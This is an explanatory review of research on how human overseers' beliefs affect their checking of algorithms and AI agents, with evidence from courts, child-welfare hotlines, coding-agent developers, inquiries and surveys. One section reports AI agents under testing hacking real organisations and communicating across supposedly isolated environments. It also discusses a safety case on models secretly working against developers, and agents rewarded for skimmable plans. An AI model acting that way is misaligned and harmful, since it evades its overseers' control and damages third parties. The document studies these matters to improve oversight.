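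They then repeated the exercise for defendants with risk scores below various cutoffs, which let them compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. For the roughly 80 percent of defendants the algorithm would have released, the estimate was 13.8 percent.

Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate separates her predictions from her leniency. If she ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does but wants to release more people, she will go further down the same list, and her results will match the algorithm's at that release rate. She can do better or worse only by ranking defendants differently. In terms of the override threshold, the comparison tests her estimates of the risk, not how she weighs the two kinds of mistake.

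About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. That figure is much less certain, with a 95 percent interval from about 41 to 97 percent.

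The judges' choices appear to have contained little information about risk. They released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct, compared with an expected 14.7 percent if they had released everyone. These figures imply that only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, a lower rate than among those the judges did release. But the 14.7 percent has a margin of error of about two points, so the rate for jailed defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20 percent.

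A judge would find this hard to notice, because she never hears about the people she jailed who would have caused no trouble.

### What the better judges did differently

About 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Those who did worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do worse in the second half too. Better judges did not override the algorithm less often. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training didn't predict performance either. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but this was the only significant result among eight characteristics, and only just, so it could easily be due to chance.

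To look for other differences, the researchers compared a "high-skill" group of judges with the rest. They put a judge in this group if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, so despite its name, the group may well include judges who did worse.

Both groups of judges used the information in the algorithm in much the same way, but they differed in how they used everything else. Most judges made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted under five minutes, so Angelova and colleagues could see most of what the judges had seen. Low-skill judges were less likely than the others to release people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, although neither predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, although such accusations did predict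 misconduct.

When the researchers asked the judges what mattered in setting money bail, the low-skill group gave much more weight to demographic factors such as race. The others gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford. These answers are closer to a record of belief than the court files are. They concern the defendants rather than the algorithm, so they suggest that the weaker judges were mistaken about the defendants. A briefing on the algorithm's accuracy might persuade such a judge to defer to it more often, but she wouldn't learn which of her reasons for overriding it were bad.

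The judges could also have been pursuing aims the law did not allow, such as keeping parents with their children, which would make them look like poor predictors even if they were not. The researchers found similar results when they counted only violent offences, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and education levels. This makes a single hidden aim less likely, though tests of this kind cannot exclude every private motive.

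### When fear of blame looks like a belief

Judges released fewer defendants after someone on pretrial release in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime. Their release rate was 5.4 percentage points lower for the next four shifts, then returned to normal. The defendants in those shifts were no more dangerous than earlier ones, and the judge who heard the violent case was usually not the one who had released the person arrested.

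Angelova and colleagues interpret the drop as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. It was 5.6 points among low-skill judges, while high-skill judges hardly changed. The difference between the groups falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Alternatively, a judge might have kept her estimate of the risk but become more afraid of appearing in the newspaper, which would produce the same pattern in the records.

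Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Beliefs can't easily explain this pattern, because judges are unlikely to have trusted the algorithm more for only a few weeks before an election.

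Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a change in Kentucky to separate the effect of advice more cleanly from the effect of a prediction. Judges there already saw risk scores, and in June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter summary of the study. For cases near the cut-off, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent.

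The recommendation gave the judge no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that it reduced the harm a mistake would do to her, because she could share the responsibility. If she released someone who then committed a crime, she could point out that she had followed official advice. In the log, this would look like greater trust in the algorithm.

Judges also differed in how closely they followed the advice. As a result, the gap between Black and white defendants in how often they received lenient bail grew, even among people with identical risk scores. The same advice can therefore produce unequal results when overseers differ in how closely they follow it, regardless of what the score contains.

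### A hotline with faulty scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the decisions of child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers answered a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and decided which reports to investigate. A program gave each report a risk score, but because of a technical fault, some of the scores it displayed were wrong. The bail records contain no case in which the algorithm was known to have malfunctioned.

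The researchers could work out what the score should have been and compare it with the one the worker saw. Workers were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong than when it was right, even in cases where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not correct every error, but they did better than one would expect if they had simply accepted the scores they saw.

This contrasts with the heart-sound experiment, in which physicians gave up correct first answers when the AI was wrong. The hotline workers had evidence of their own, including what the caller had said and the family's records, so a family with a long history of serious reports would not look low-risk to them just because the program gave it a low score.

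The workers could have produced this result without detecting a malfunction. A worker who ignored the program and relied on her own judgement would still disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones, as long as her judgement was right more often than not. The researchers showed that the workers' decisions changed when the county introduced the program, so the workers were not ignoring it altogether. But the records can't show whether a worker thought the score was wrong or merely gave more weight to the caller's account.

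That difference matters less to the county than it might seem, because workers who give a score only moderate weight will limit the damage from an unknown fault even if they have no opinion on how reliable the program is. They will also lose some of the benefit when the program is right. Whether the reduced damage outweighs the lost benefit depends on how often the program fails, which is hard to know in advance when a fault is hidden.

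### Developers who oversee coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a test program. The developer who gives it a task usually has to check the result. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they checked the agents' work. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and twelve used agents every day.

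The developers put much of their effort into preparation. Before the agent started, they wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete, and drafted plans with it. They rarely watched it work. They reviewed the result afterwards, and the researchers found that they took several shortcuts in these reviews.

Some developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. One read the plan and the final result but said of the steps between them, "I don't care what it does in between." Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd, and some trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about. One developer had used an agent to write a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line but said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

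The beliefs behind these shortcuts are hard to give up because they are partly true. Suppose an agent's code is wrong 20 percent of the time, and the tests catch 60 percent of the faulty code and never reject good code. About 9 percent of the code that passes is then still wrong. Passing the tests cuts the risk by more than half, but a developer who treats a pass as proof will stop looking for the remaining errors. If the agent also wrote the tests, they may miss the same cases it overlooked when writing the code.

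A plan records only what the agent was going to do, and several developers had seen agents depart from their instructions. One said that an agent starts "doing random things" after 30 minutes to an hour. Another ran the same request through two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents trained on similar code may make the same mistake.

The interviews give some evidence that the developers believed plans and tests were reliable, and some that they only acted as if they did. The developer who moved to detailed written plans explained that checking every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast." He may have known the risk and accepted it to save time. Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky habits or ways of coping, and settled on calling them imperfect but necessary. One developer didn't use them, and instead read and approved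 every line because colleagues would ask him how the code worked.

The study can't show how common the shortcuts are, or how many errors they let through, because nobody checked the developers' code. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small jobs, which made it easier to skip watching the agents work. Developers who now leave agents working for hours can miss more, and we can't tell from the interviews whether they check more carefully as a result.

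*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites the interviews to support the broader claim that overseeing AI agents gradually weakens the skills needed to oversee them. The interviews are weak evidence for this claim. They took place once, so they can't show a decline, and the developers may have taken similar shortcuts when they reviewed colleagues' code. Passi worked on both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

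Mitchell and colleagues raise the plausible concern that if a company counts approvals as successes and trains its agents on them, the approvals of tired developers will reward plans that are pleasant to skim. They describe this feedback loop as possible but don't report a measured case. The simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of the ball in the same way, except that a misleading camera angle, rather than fatigue, led people to approve the wrong behavior.

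### What an approval rate can show

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of these requests. The company linked this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that anyone holds a false belief. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, and the user rejects 70. Her approval rate is 93 percent whether she rejected all 50 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones out of caution, or rejected 70 harmless requests and let all 50 harmful ones through. If most requests are to read a file or run a test, approving nearly all of them is the right decision.

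Even careless approval can have several causes. One user may wrongly believe that the agent never does anything dangerous. Another, like the reviewer in the contracting models, may know the exact risk and find that reading every request takes more effort than it is worth. A third may be working on a disposable copy of her files, where a dangerous command would do no harm.

People may also switch from approving each action to interrupting the agent while it works. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have learned that reviewing individual requests is a poor way to find problems. They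 may also have given the agent harder jobs, in which more goes wrong. Either way, oversight appears to fall if measured only by permissions and to rise if measured only by interruptions.

### Inquiries into what people believed

Official inquiries can obtain emails and question witnesses to establish what people knew on a given date, which logs can't show. A large example is the public inquiry into the British Post Office's Horizon system. Horizon was accounting software rather than AI, but the case depended on whether people believed a computer.

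The Post Office introduced Horizon in its branches from 1999. The software, supplied by Fujitsu, sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Investigators took the figures as evidence of theft, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran branches. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the branch managers had no access to the records they needed to provide that evidence.

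How investigators interpreted a shortfall depended on how reliable they believed the Horizon software was. Suppose that in a given month one branch manager in 1,000 steals, and an investigator believes that software errors cause a shortfall in only one branch in 10,000. He should then be about 91 percent sure that a shortfall means theft. If software errors are really as common as theft, the correct probability is 50 percent. Each conviction would also strengthen his belief in the software, because it would look like another case in which Horizon's figures had been correct.

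But the Horizon case involved more than honest error. In July 2013, a barrister warned the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office still defended the system in court until December 2019, when a High Court judge found that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. In the first volume of his final report (2025), the inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, concluded that a number of Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original system could make errors, yet the Post Office maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate."

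"Knew or should have known" covers both an investigator who held a false belief because they had heard only assurances and a manager who had read about the bugs and kept quiet. Better information would have helped the investigator, but the manager already had it. The case also shows how an organisation can keep well-meaning staff mistaken by failing to pass on what some of its people know.

In March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel was there only to supervise the car and take over if something went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report on the crash found that the operator had been looking at her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than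 five seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and linked it to automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that can set in when a system usually works. It inferred this from where she looked and had no measure of how likely she thought a failure was. She may have overestimated the car, which Sterz and colleagues would call a lack of knowledge. Or she may have known that it could fail but been unable to watch an uneventful road for hours, which they would call a lack of self-control.

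The evidence about Uber's assumptions is clearer. Its design relied on the operator to step in when the software couldn't avoid a collision. Yet Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash, and its managers seldom looked at the video that would have shown whether operators were watching the road. The board criticised the company for this. Uber acted as if it could count on the operator's attention, although it could have learned from the video that it couldn't.

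### Test environments that staff thought were closed

In 2026, two AI companies disclosed that they had been wrong about their own test environments. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in an environment that staff believed was isolated. Between July 11 and 13, the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16. OpenAI established on July 20, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be cut off from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

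Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests, in incidents dating back to April. The company said the tests had been misconfigured. If so, the people running them had believed for up to three months that the targets were part of the exercise or out of reach.

This kind of belief can keep an overseer from stepping in even when she has an accurate view of the AI. The testers knew that the agents could hack, because they were measuring that ability, but they misjudged the harm. Under the override rule, an overseer who expects less harm from a missed error must be surer before she steps in. If she thinks nothing can leave the test environment, her threshold rises to nearly 100 percent. An agent that breaks into a server then looks like a good test result, and she could watch every step without seeing a reason to stop it.

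Companies also make assumptions about human review when they argue that a system is safe. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. One premise was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human employees from doing severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that the company had assumed this without showing it. DeepMind had promised threat modelling and examples but gave only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. It did not specify who would review the AI's work, how fast they could step in, or what authority they would have.

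The premise may still be true. DeepMind's reviewers may be excellent, and the company listed several reasons why oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of people. Barrett and colleagues also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They object that a reader can't tell whether the belief in human review is correct. Uber's managers were in a similar position before the crash, except that they had the video to check.

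### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Inquiries begin after a disaster, and this affects what they find. People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. Each call from a branch manager who said the figures were wrong now sounds like a warning about Horizon, but the person who answered it in 2003 may have thought it sounded like the calls from people who had made mistakes in their own accounts. To judge fairly what she should have believed, investigators would also need the calls that turned out to be user error, which they have less reason to collect.

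Investigating only companies that had accidents can also make overconfidence look like a cause when it isn't. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 companies overestimate their automated systems, and that 1 percent of companies have a serious accident whatever they believe. Investigators would find overconfidence at about eight of the ten companies that had accidents, and it would look like the main cause even though it had no effect. To discover this, they would also have to investigate companies that had no accident, which is rarely done.

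Inquiries are better at showing how a false belief arose and survived than at showing how much harm such beliefs do in general. The Horizon documents can show who received a warning and what they did with it, but not how many other organisations trusted faulty software and happened not to prosecute anyone.

The bail and hotline studies are less exposed to this problem because the researchers included ordinary decisions, whether or not they ended badly. In Allegheny County, a technical fault determined which scores were wrong, so nobody chose those cases because a child had come to harm. These studies still depend on organisations keeping good records and letting outsiders see them, and on someone discovering that the scores were wrong. If a county never recalculates its scores, researchers cannot tell whether its workers are catching most of the errors or none of them.

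## Surveys: how the beliefs of overseers and experts differ from the public's

Surveys record what people say they believe, which logs rarely do. But most surveys about AI compare AI experts with the general public, while most overseers are teachers, clinicians, officials, engineers or managers. A nurse who checks sepsis alerts knows more about sepsis than most AI researchers do, but may know no more about AI than her patients, so we can't infer her beliefs from a survey of researchers. These surveys still give some idea of what to look for in overseers, because they can show how beliefs vary with knowledge of AI and with the kind of work people do.

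The professionals in the experiments described earlier held different views of AI. Most of the radiologists thought their AI was accurate, for example, while the Greek teachers were on average unwilling to let AI grade. The two groups answered very different questions, so the results don't show that teachers are more sceptical than radiologists.

### What experts and the public expect

The best-known comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It recruited the adults by sampling home addresses at random and weighted their answers to match the population. The experts lived in the United States and had written or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences.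 Because there are no reliable figures on the make-up of AI experts in general, Pew left the experts' answers unweighted and warns that they represent only the people who replied.

| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
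| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Have little or no control over AI in their lives | 46% | 59% |
| Want more control over it | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |
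| Have little or no confidence in government to regulate AI well | 53% | 62% |

Experts are much more hopeful about AI in general than the public, but they worry about as much about inaccurate information and bias, which are the faults an overseer has to catch. Experts are also more pessimistic on some questions. For example, 62 percent of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of adults, although fewer experts than adults expect it to reduce the number of jobs overall (39 and 64 percent).

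The Pew report contains little about officials, because too few experts working in government replied for the researchers to report their answers separately. Sixty percent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a more recent survey, conducted in April and May 2026. The institute regularly collects forecasts from a panel of experts (AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers), from superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and from members of the public. In this survey, 57.5 percent of experts, 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United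 States over the next 20 years.

The experts' figure is close to Pew's, but the public's is 25 points higher. Americans may have become more hopeful since 2024, but the panel's makeup may also have raised the figure. Most of its public members had taken part in earlier research and were unusually engaged with it. The institute weights their answers to match the population, but weighting by age or education can't correct for an unusual interest in forecasting. The share of people who choose "positive" also depends on the other answers offered. These differences between the surveys could therefore explain why the gap between experts and the public is 39 points in Pew's survey and 16 in this one, even if nobody's opinion changed.

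### Trust in the person who checks

Research summarised by In-Mind found that people are more comfortable with AI in medicine or the courts when a person takes part in the decision. They expect her to catch errors, consider their individual circumstances and show empathy. They also think she could explain the decision, that they might persuade her to change it, and that someone would be accountable if it went wrong.

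Some of these expectations can be true when others are false. A patient can hold a doctor accountable for approving a diagnosis even if the doctor was unlikely to spot the mistake in it. But persuading the doctor won't change the diagnosis if she has no authority to change it, and she can't explain it if she doesn't know how the AI reached it. In-Mind also reports that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone, so expecting the doctor to catch errors is often too optimistic. Even a purely symbolic human role can make a decision feel familiar, as a picture of a credit card does when someone pays by phone.

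This trust in the individual overseer contrasts with the Pew results, in which 62 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively and 59 percent had little or none in companies to use it responsibly. Governments and companies choose the overseers, set their caseloads and decide whether they may say no. If the same people hold both views, they trust overseers more than the organisations that determine whether overseers can do their jobs.

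### When a difference is a bias

A survey can show that two groups disagree, but not which of them is mistaken. Suppose doctors think a scan-reading tool misses 5 percent of bleeds, and patients think it misses 15 percent. If it misses 10 percent, both groups are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. If it misses 15 percent, the patients are right and the doctors' estimate is a third of the true rate. The survey results would be the same in both cases, so the only way to find out which is true is to check the scans.

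Agreement isn't proof of accuracy either. Experts and the public could both be too worried about bias in AI decisions, or not worried enough.

Researchers could check the answers to some survey questions, though not whether people ought to be more excited than concerned about AI. The Pew Research Center asked experts how often people in the United States interact with AI, and 79 percent said almost constantly or several times a day. Only 27 percent of adults thought they themselves did so that often. Researchers could test these answers by agreeing on what counts as AI and then recording what people do on their phones and computers. If spam filters and film recommendations count, the experts are probably closer to the truth.

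### Forecasts with known outcomes

Forecasts are useful here because they can later be checked against what happened. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics took part in a forecasting tournament, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Experts had put the chance of that at 8.6 percent and superforecasters at 2.3 percent.

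All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved. Someone who misjudged that would have been wrong on every one, so the results are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones. They still show that informed people can err in the same direction.

The institute's panel made a similar error more recently. In late 2025 it forecast the best score that any AI would achieve on a set of hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A comment on the article points out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five solved. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though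 no single model had solved more than one. The forecast was too low, but a difference of two or three problems is too small to show by how much.

In the survey of April and May 2026, all three groups made a forecast on the same item. METR measures the length of software task that an AI can complete with a given chance of success, where length is the time a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on April 20, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success. The panel forecast what this length would be at the end of 2026 and when it would reach 8 hours.

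| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On May 8, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts were for the highest figure by the end of the year, which can't be lower than that unless METR revises its measurement. The public's median is already six minutes too low. The experts' median will also be too low if a later model exceeds that result by more than 18 minutes, and the superforecasters' will be if one exceeds it by more than 24. With over seven months to go, all three medians were likely to be too low. The survey stayed open until May 11, so a few people could have seen the result before they answered, which would make the forecasts look better than they were.

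The groups' forecasts for 2026 hardly differ, but their dates for when AI will manage 8-hour tasks span nine years. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes about 2.4 doublings. Counting to the middle of each forecast year, the superforecasters' date implies a doubling roughly every 11 months, the experts' date every 21 months, and the public's every four and a half years. The first doubling came within three weeks of the survey's opening. A single new model doesn't establish a trend, but progress would now have to slow drastically for the public's forecast to be right.

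The panel's views have shifted somewhat. In mid-2025 and in 2026, members rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rose by 0.39 points for superforecasters (to 7.89), 0.20 for experts (to 8.06) and 0.07 for the public (to 7.25). Superforecasters had underestimated AI most in the 2022 tournament, so their larger revision is consistent with learning from their errors.

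The institute also compares superforecasters with AI systems, and its July analysis found the two equally accurate on a changing set of questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment recruits superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is to the design of the comparison and doesn't depend on that interest. The July analysis doesn't compare experts with the public.

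### Capability, harm and what is acceptable

METR's measure concerns capability, but overseers also need beliefs about other things. Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that reads brain scans in seconds but misses some bleeds. An AI researcher may know best how often the tool will miss a bleed, and a neurologist may know best how often a missed bleed will injure the patient. Neither has special authority on whether quicker results for everyone are worth a few more injuries, and a patient's answer deserves as much weight as the researcher's.

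In terms of the override rule, expertise in AI improves an overseer's estimate of the chance that an output is wrong, but it doesn't determine how she should weigh a missed bleed against a needless operation. So if an expert would accept an output that a member of the public would reject, the member of the public may be misinformed about the tool, or the two may weigh the harms differently. Pew's question about excitement and concern can't distinguish these cases, because a person's answer may reflect what she thinks AI will be able to do, what harm she expects from it, and how much harm she would tolerate.

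*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 international AI experts answered the same questions over several rounds and could revise their answers between rounds. They rated the probability and the severity of 24 risks separately. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10 percent if current practices continue. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

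These risks overlap, since a single cyberattack could count under several headings, but if they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be over 85 percent. We will know fairly soon how well the experts' forecast holds up. A heavy financial loss would count even if nobody died, so the forecast could prove accurate without their worst fears coming true. The same experts assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to AI developers and governments. This is a judgement about who ought to act, so outcomes in 2030 can't prove it right or wrong.

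Being right about capability doesn't make someone a reliable judge of extreme risks either. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with the probability they gave to a disaster for humanity by 2100.

### Why the groups differ

Knowledge explains part of the gap. In the 2022 tournament, a sample of educated members of the public did much worse than the experts and superforecasters, scoring about as well as the bottom 3 percent of them across all 38 questions, not just those on AI. But in the 2026 panel the public expected slower progress than the experts, and progress has so far been faster than either group expected. If the wider public also underestimates AI, its greater concern can't come from an exaggerated idea of what AI can do. Teaching people how capable these systems are might correct their forecasts and also make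 them more worried.

Experts have also seen AI succeed more often. Nearly all of the experts in the Pew survey (98 percent) had used a chatbot, compared with a third of adults. Among those who had used one, 61 percent of experts and 33 percent of adults found it extremely or very helpful. That works out to about 60 percent of all the experts and 11 percent of all adults. This experience could have made the experts optimistic, or optimistic people could have been more likely to become experts and to keep using chatbots. Experts may also ask for things that chatbots do well, such as computer code, in which case their successes would be a poor guide to how a chatbot performs for a social worker.

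A professional stake in AI could make experts see it too favourably. The difference between university and company experts in the Pew survey fits this, though people who distrust AI companies are also less likely to work for them. Forecasts show less sign of this effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of the professions on its panel, even though some stand to gain much more from AI than others. The median expert expected slower progress than the leaders of the main AI companies, who have an interest in high expectations but also see unreleased systems.

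In the 2022 tournament, climate experts overestimated green technology by more than superforecasters did. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. AI experts also expected more of their field's technology than superforecasters did, but this made them more accurate. Their smaller error may therefore be partly due to a general optimism about their own field that happened to be justified.

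The makeup of a sample also affects its results. Judging from Pew's figures, about three quarters of the experts were men. Of the men, 63 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with only 36 percent of the women. If half of the experts had been women, and each group had answered in the same proportions, about 50 percent of the sample would have expected a positive effect instead of 56 percent. Only 17 percent of the public did, so the shortage of women explains only a small part of the gap.

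People who answer a survey can also differ from those who don't. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the round held in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group invited researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10 percent replied, and the group analysed 1,580 answers. Of these, 51 percent put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10 percent or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share among everyone invited would be about 34 percent. The share would be above 51 percent if they were less likely to reply. The survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

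Self-selection has a more obvious effect on audiences for particular events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard discussion of the subject nearly the same question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, whereas the median AI researcher had said 5 percent in 2023. The Harvard researchers also mentioned AI progress going "unimpeded" and asked people to choose a range instead of giving a number, so the audience's interest may not account for the whole difference. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey open to anyone interested. The respondents were mostly junior, expected powerful AI fairly soon and thought catastrophe relatively likely.

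The wording of a survey question can affect the results more than who answers it. AI Impacts asked researchers when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers pointed to 2042. When asked about machines taking over every occupation, their answers pointed to 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so one would expect the dates to be close. The 56-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled belief about either date and based their answers on the wording of the question. An overseer who has never thought about her system's error rate might do the same if asked for it in a survey.

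Wording can also change what an answer means. *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one result as the probability experts gave to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey had asked something else, namely what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress wouldn't be rapid, but expected a quarter of the panel to describe it that way, should have answered 25 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after the criticism.

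Some of the people most worried about catastrophe are experts, so none of these explanations supports a simple contrast between complacent experts and a fearful public. In the AI Impacts survey, 26 percent of researchers put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power at 25 percent or more. The median estimate was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. A researcher who sees a one-in-ten chance that AI will end in disaster can also expect it to help her work and benefit her country, and she might well say in the Pew survey that she is more excited than concerned.

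### From survey answers to decisions

None of these surveys checked how its respondents later treated an AI system's outputs. The closest evidence comes from experiments that recorded both opinions and decisions, usually in one session. General attitudes to AI poorly predicted the decisions of the Greek teachers and the physicians in the invented-drug experiment. Narrower beliefs, such as the Dutch police officers' trust in a particular recommendation and the radiologists' beliefs about their own accuracy, predicted decisions somewhat better.

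This pattern rests on a few experiments with very different tasks, so it only justifies asking narrower questions. A hospital could ask its nurses what share of sepsis alerts are false and how many real cases the system misses, then compare their answers with the alerts they dispute over the next six months. It would have to ask first so that the nurses' decisions during those months couldn't influence their answers. Doctors would also need to independently review a random sample of cases, including patients who triggered no alert, to establish which nurses were right.

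## Remedies that have been tried, and what the law requires

Suppose a hospital finds that its nurses underestimate how often a sepsis alert is wrong. It could tell them the true rate, show them the reasons behind each alert, have them assess the patient before seeing the alert, or take some of the checking away from them. The number of alerts they dispute afterwards won't show whether the remedy worked. By Raees and Papangelis's stricter standard, people rely on advice appropriately if they can tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The best remedies by this standard make overseers better at recognizing errors, while others only make them object more often.

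### Warnings and training

A warning is the simplest way to try to change a belief. In the experiment on classifying samples with a biased AI, people who had learned beforehand that the AI could make mistakes adopted less of its bias. But when the Joint Research Centre told hiring and banking professionals that its generic AI might lead them to discriminate, they followed it as often as other professionals followed the fair AI.

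A general warning changes only how often the overseer expects errors. It helps if she had underestimated the error rate, but otherwise it may only lead to more needless overrides. A warning about where the system tends to fail should help more.

Training can show overseers what AI failures look like. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends including real examples of wrong outputs. It cites research on industrial process control in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. For clinicians, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. It also recommends a pause whenever the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition.

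Many overseers instead first see the system succeed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

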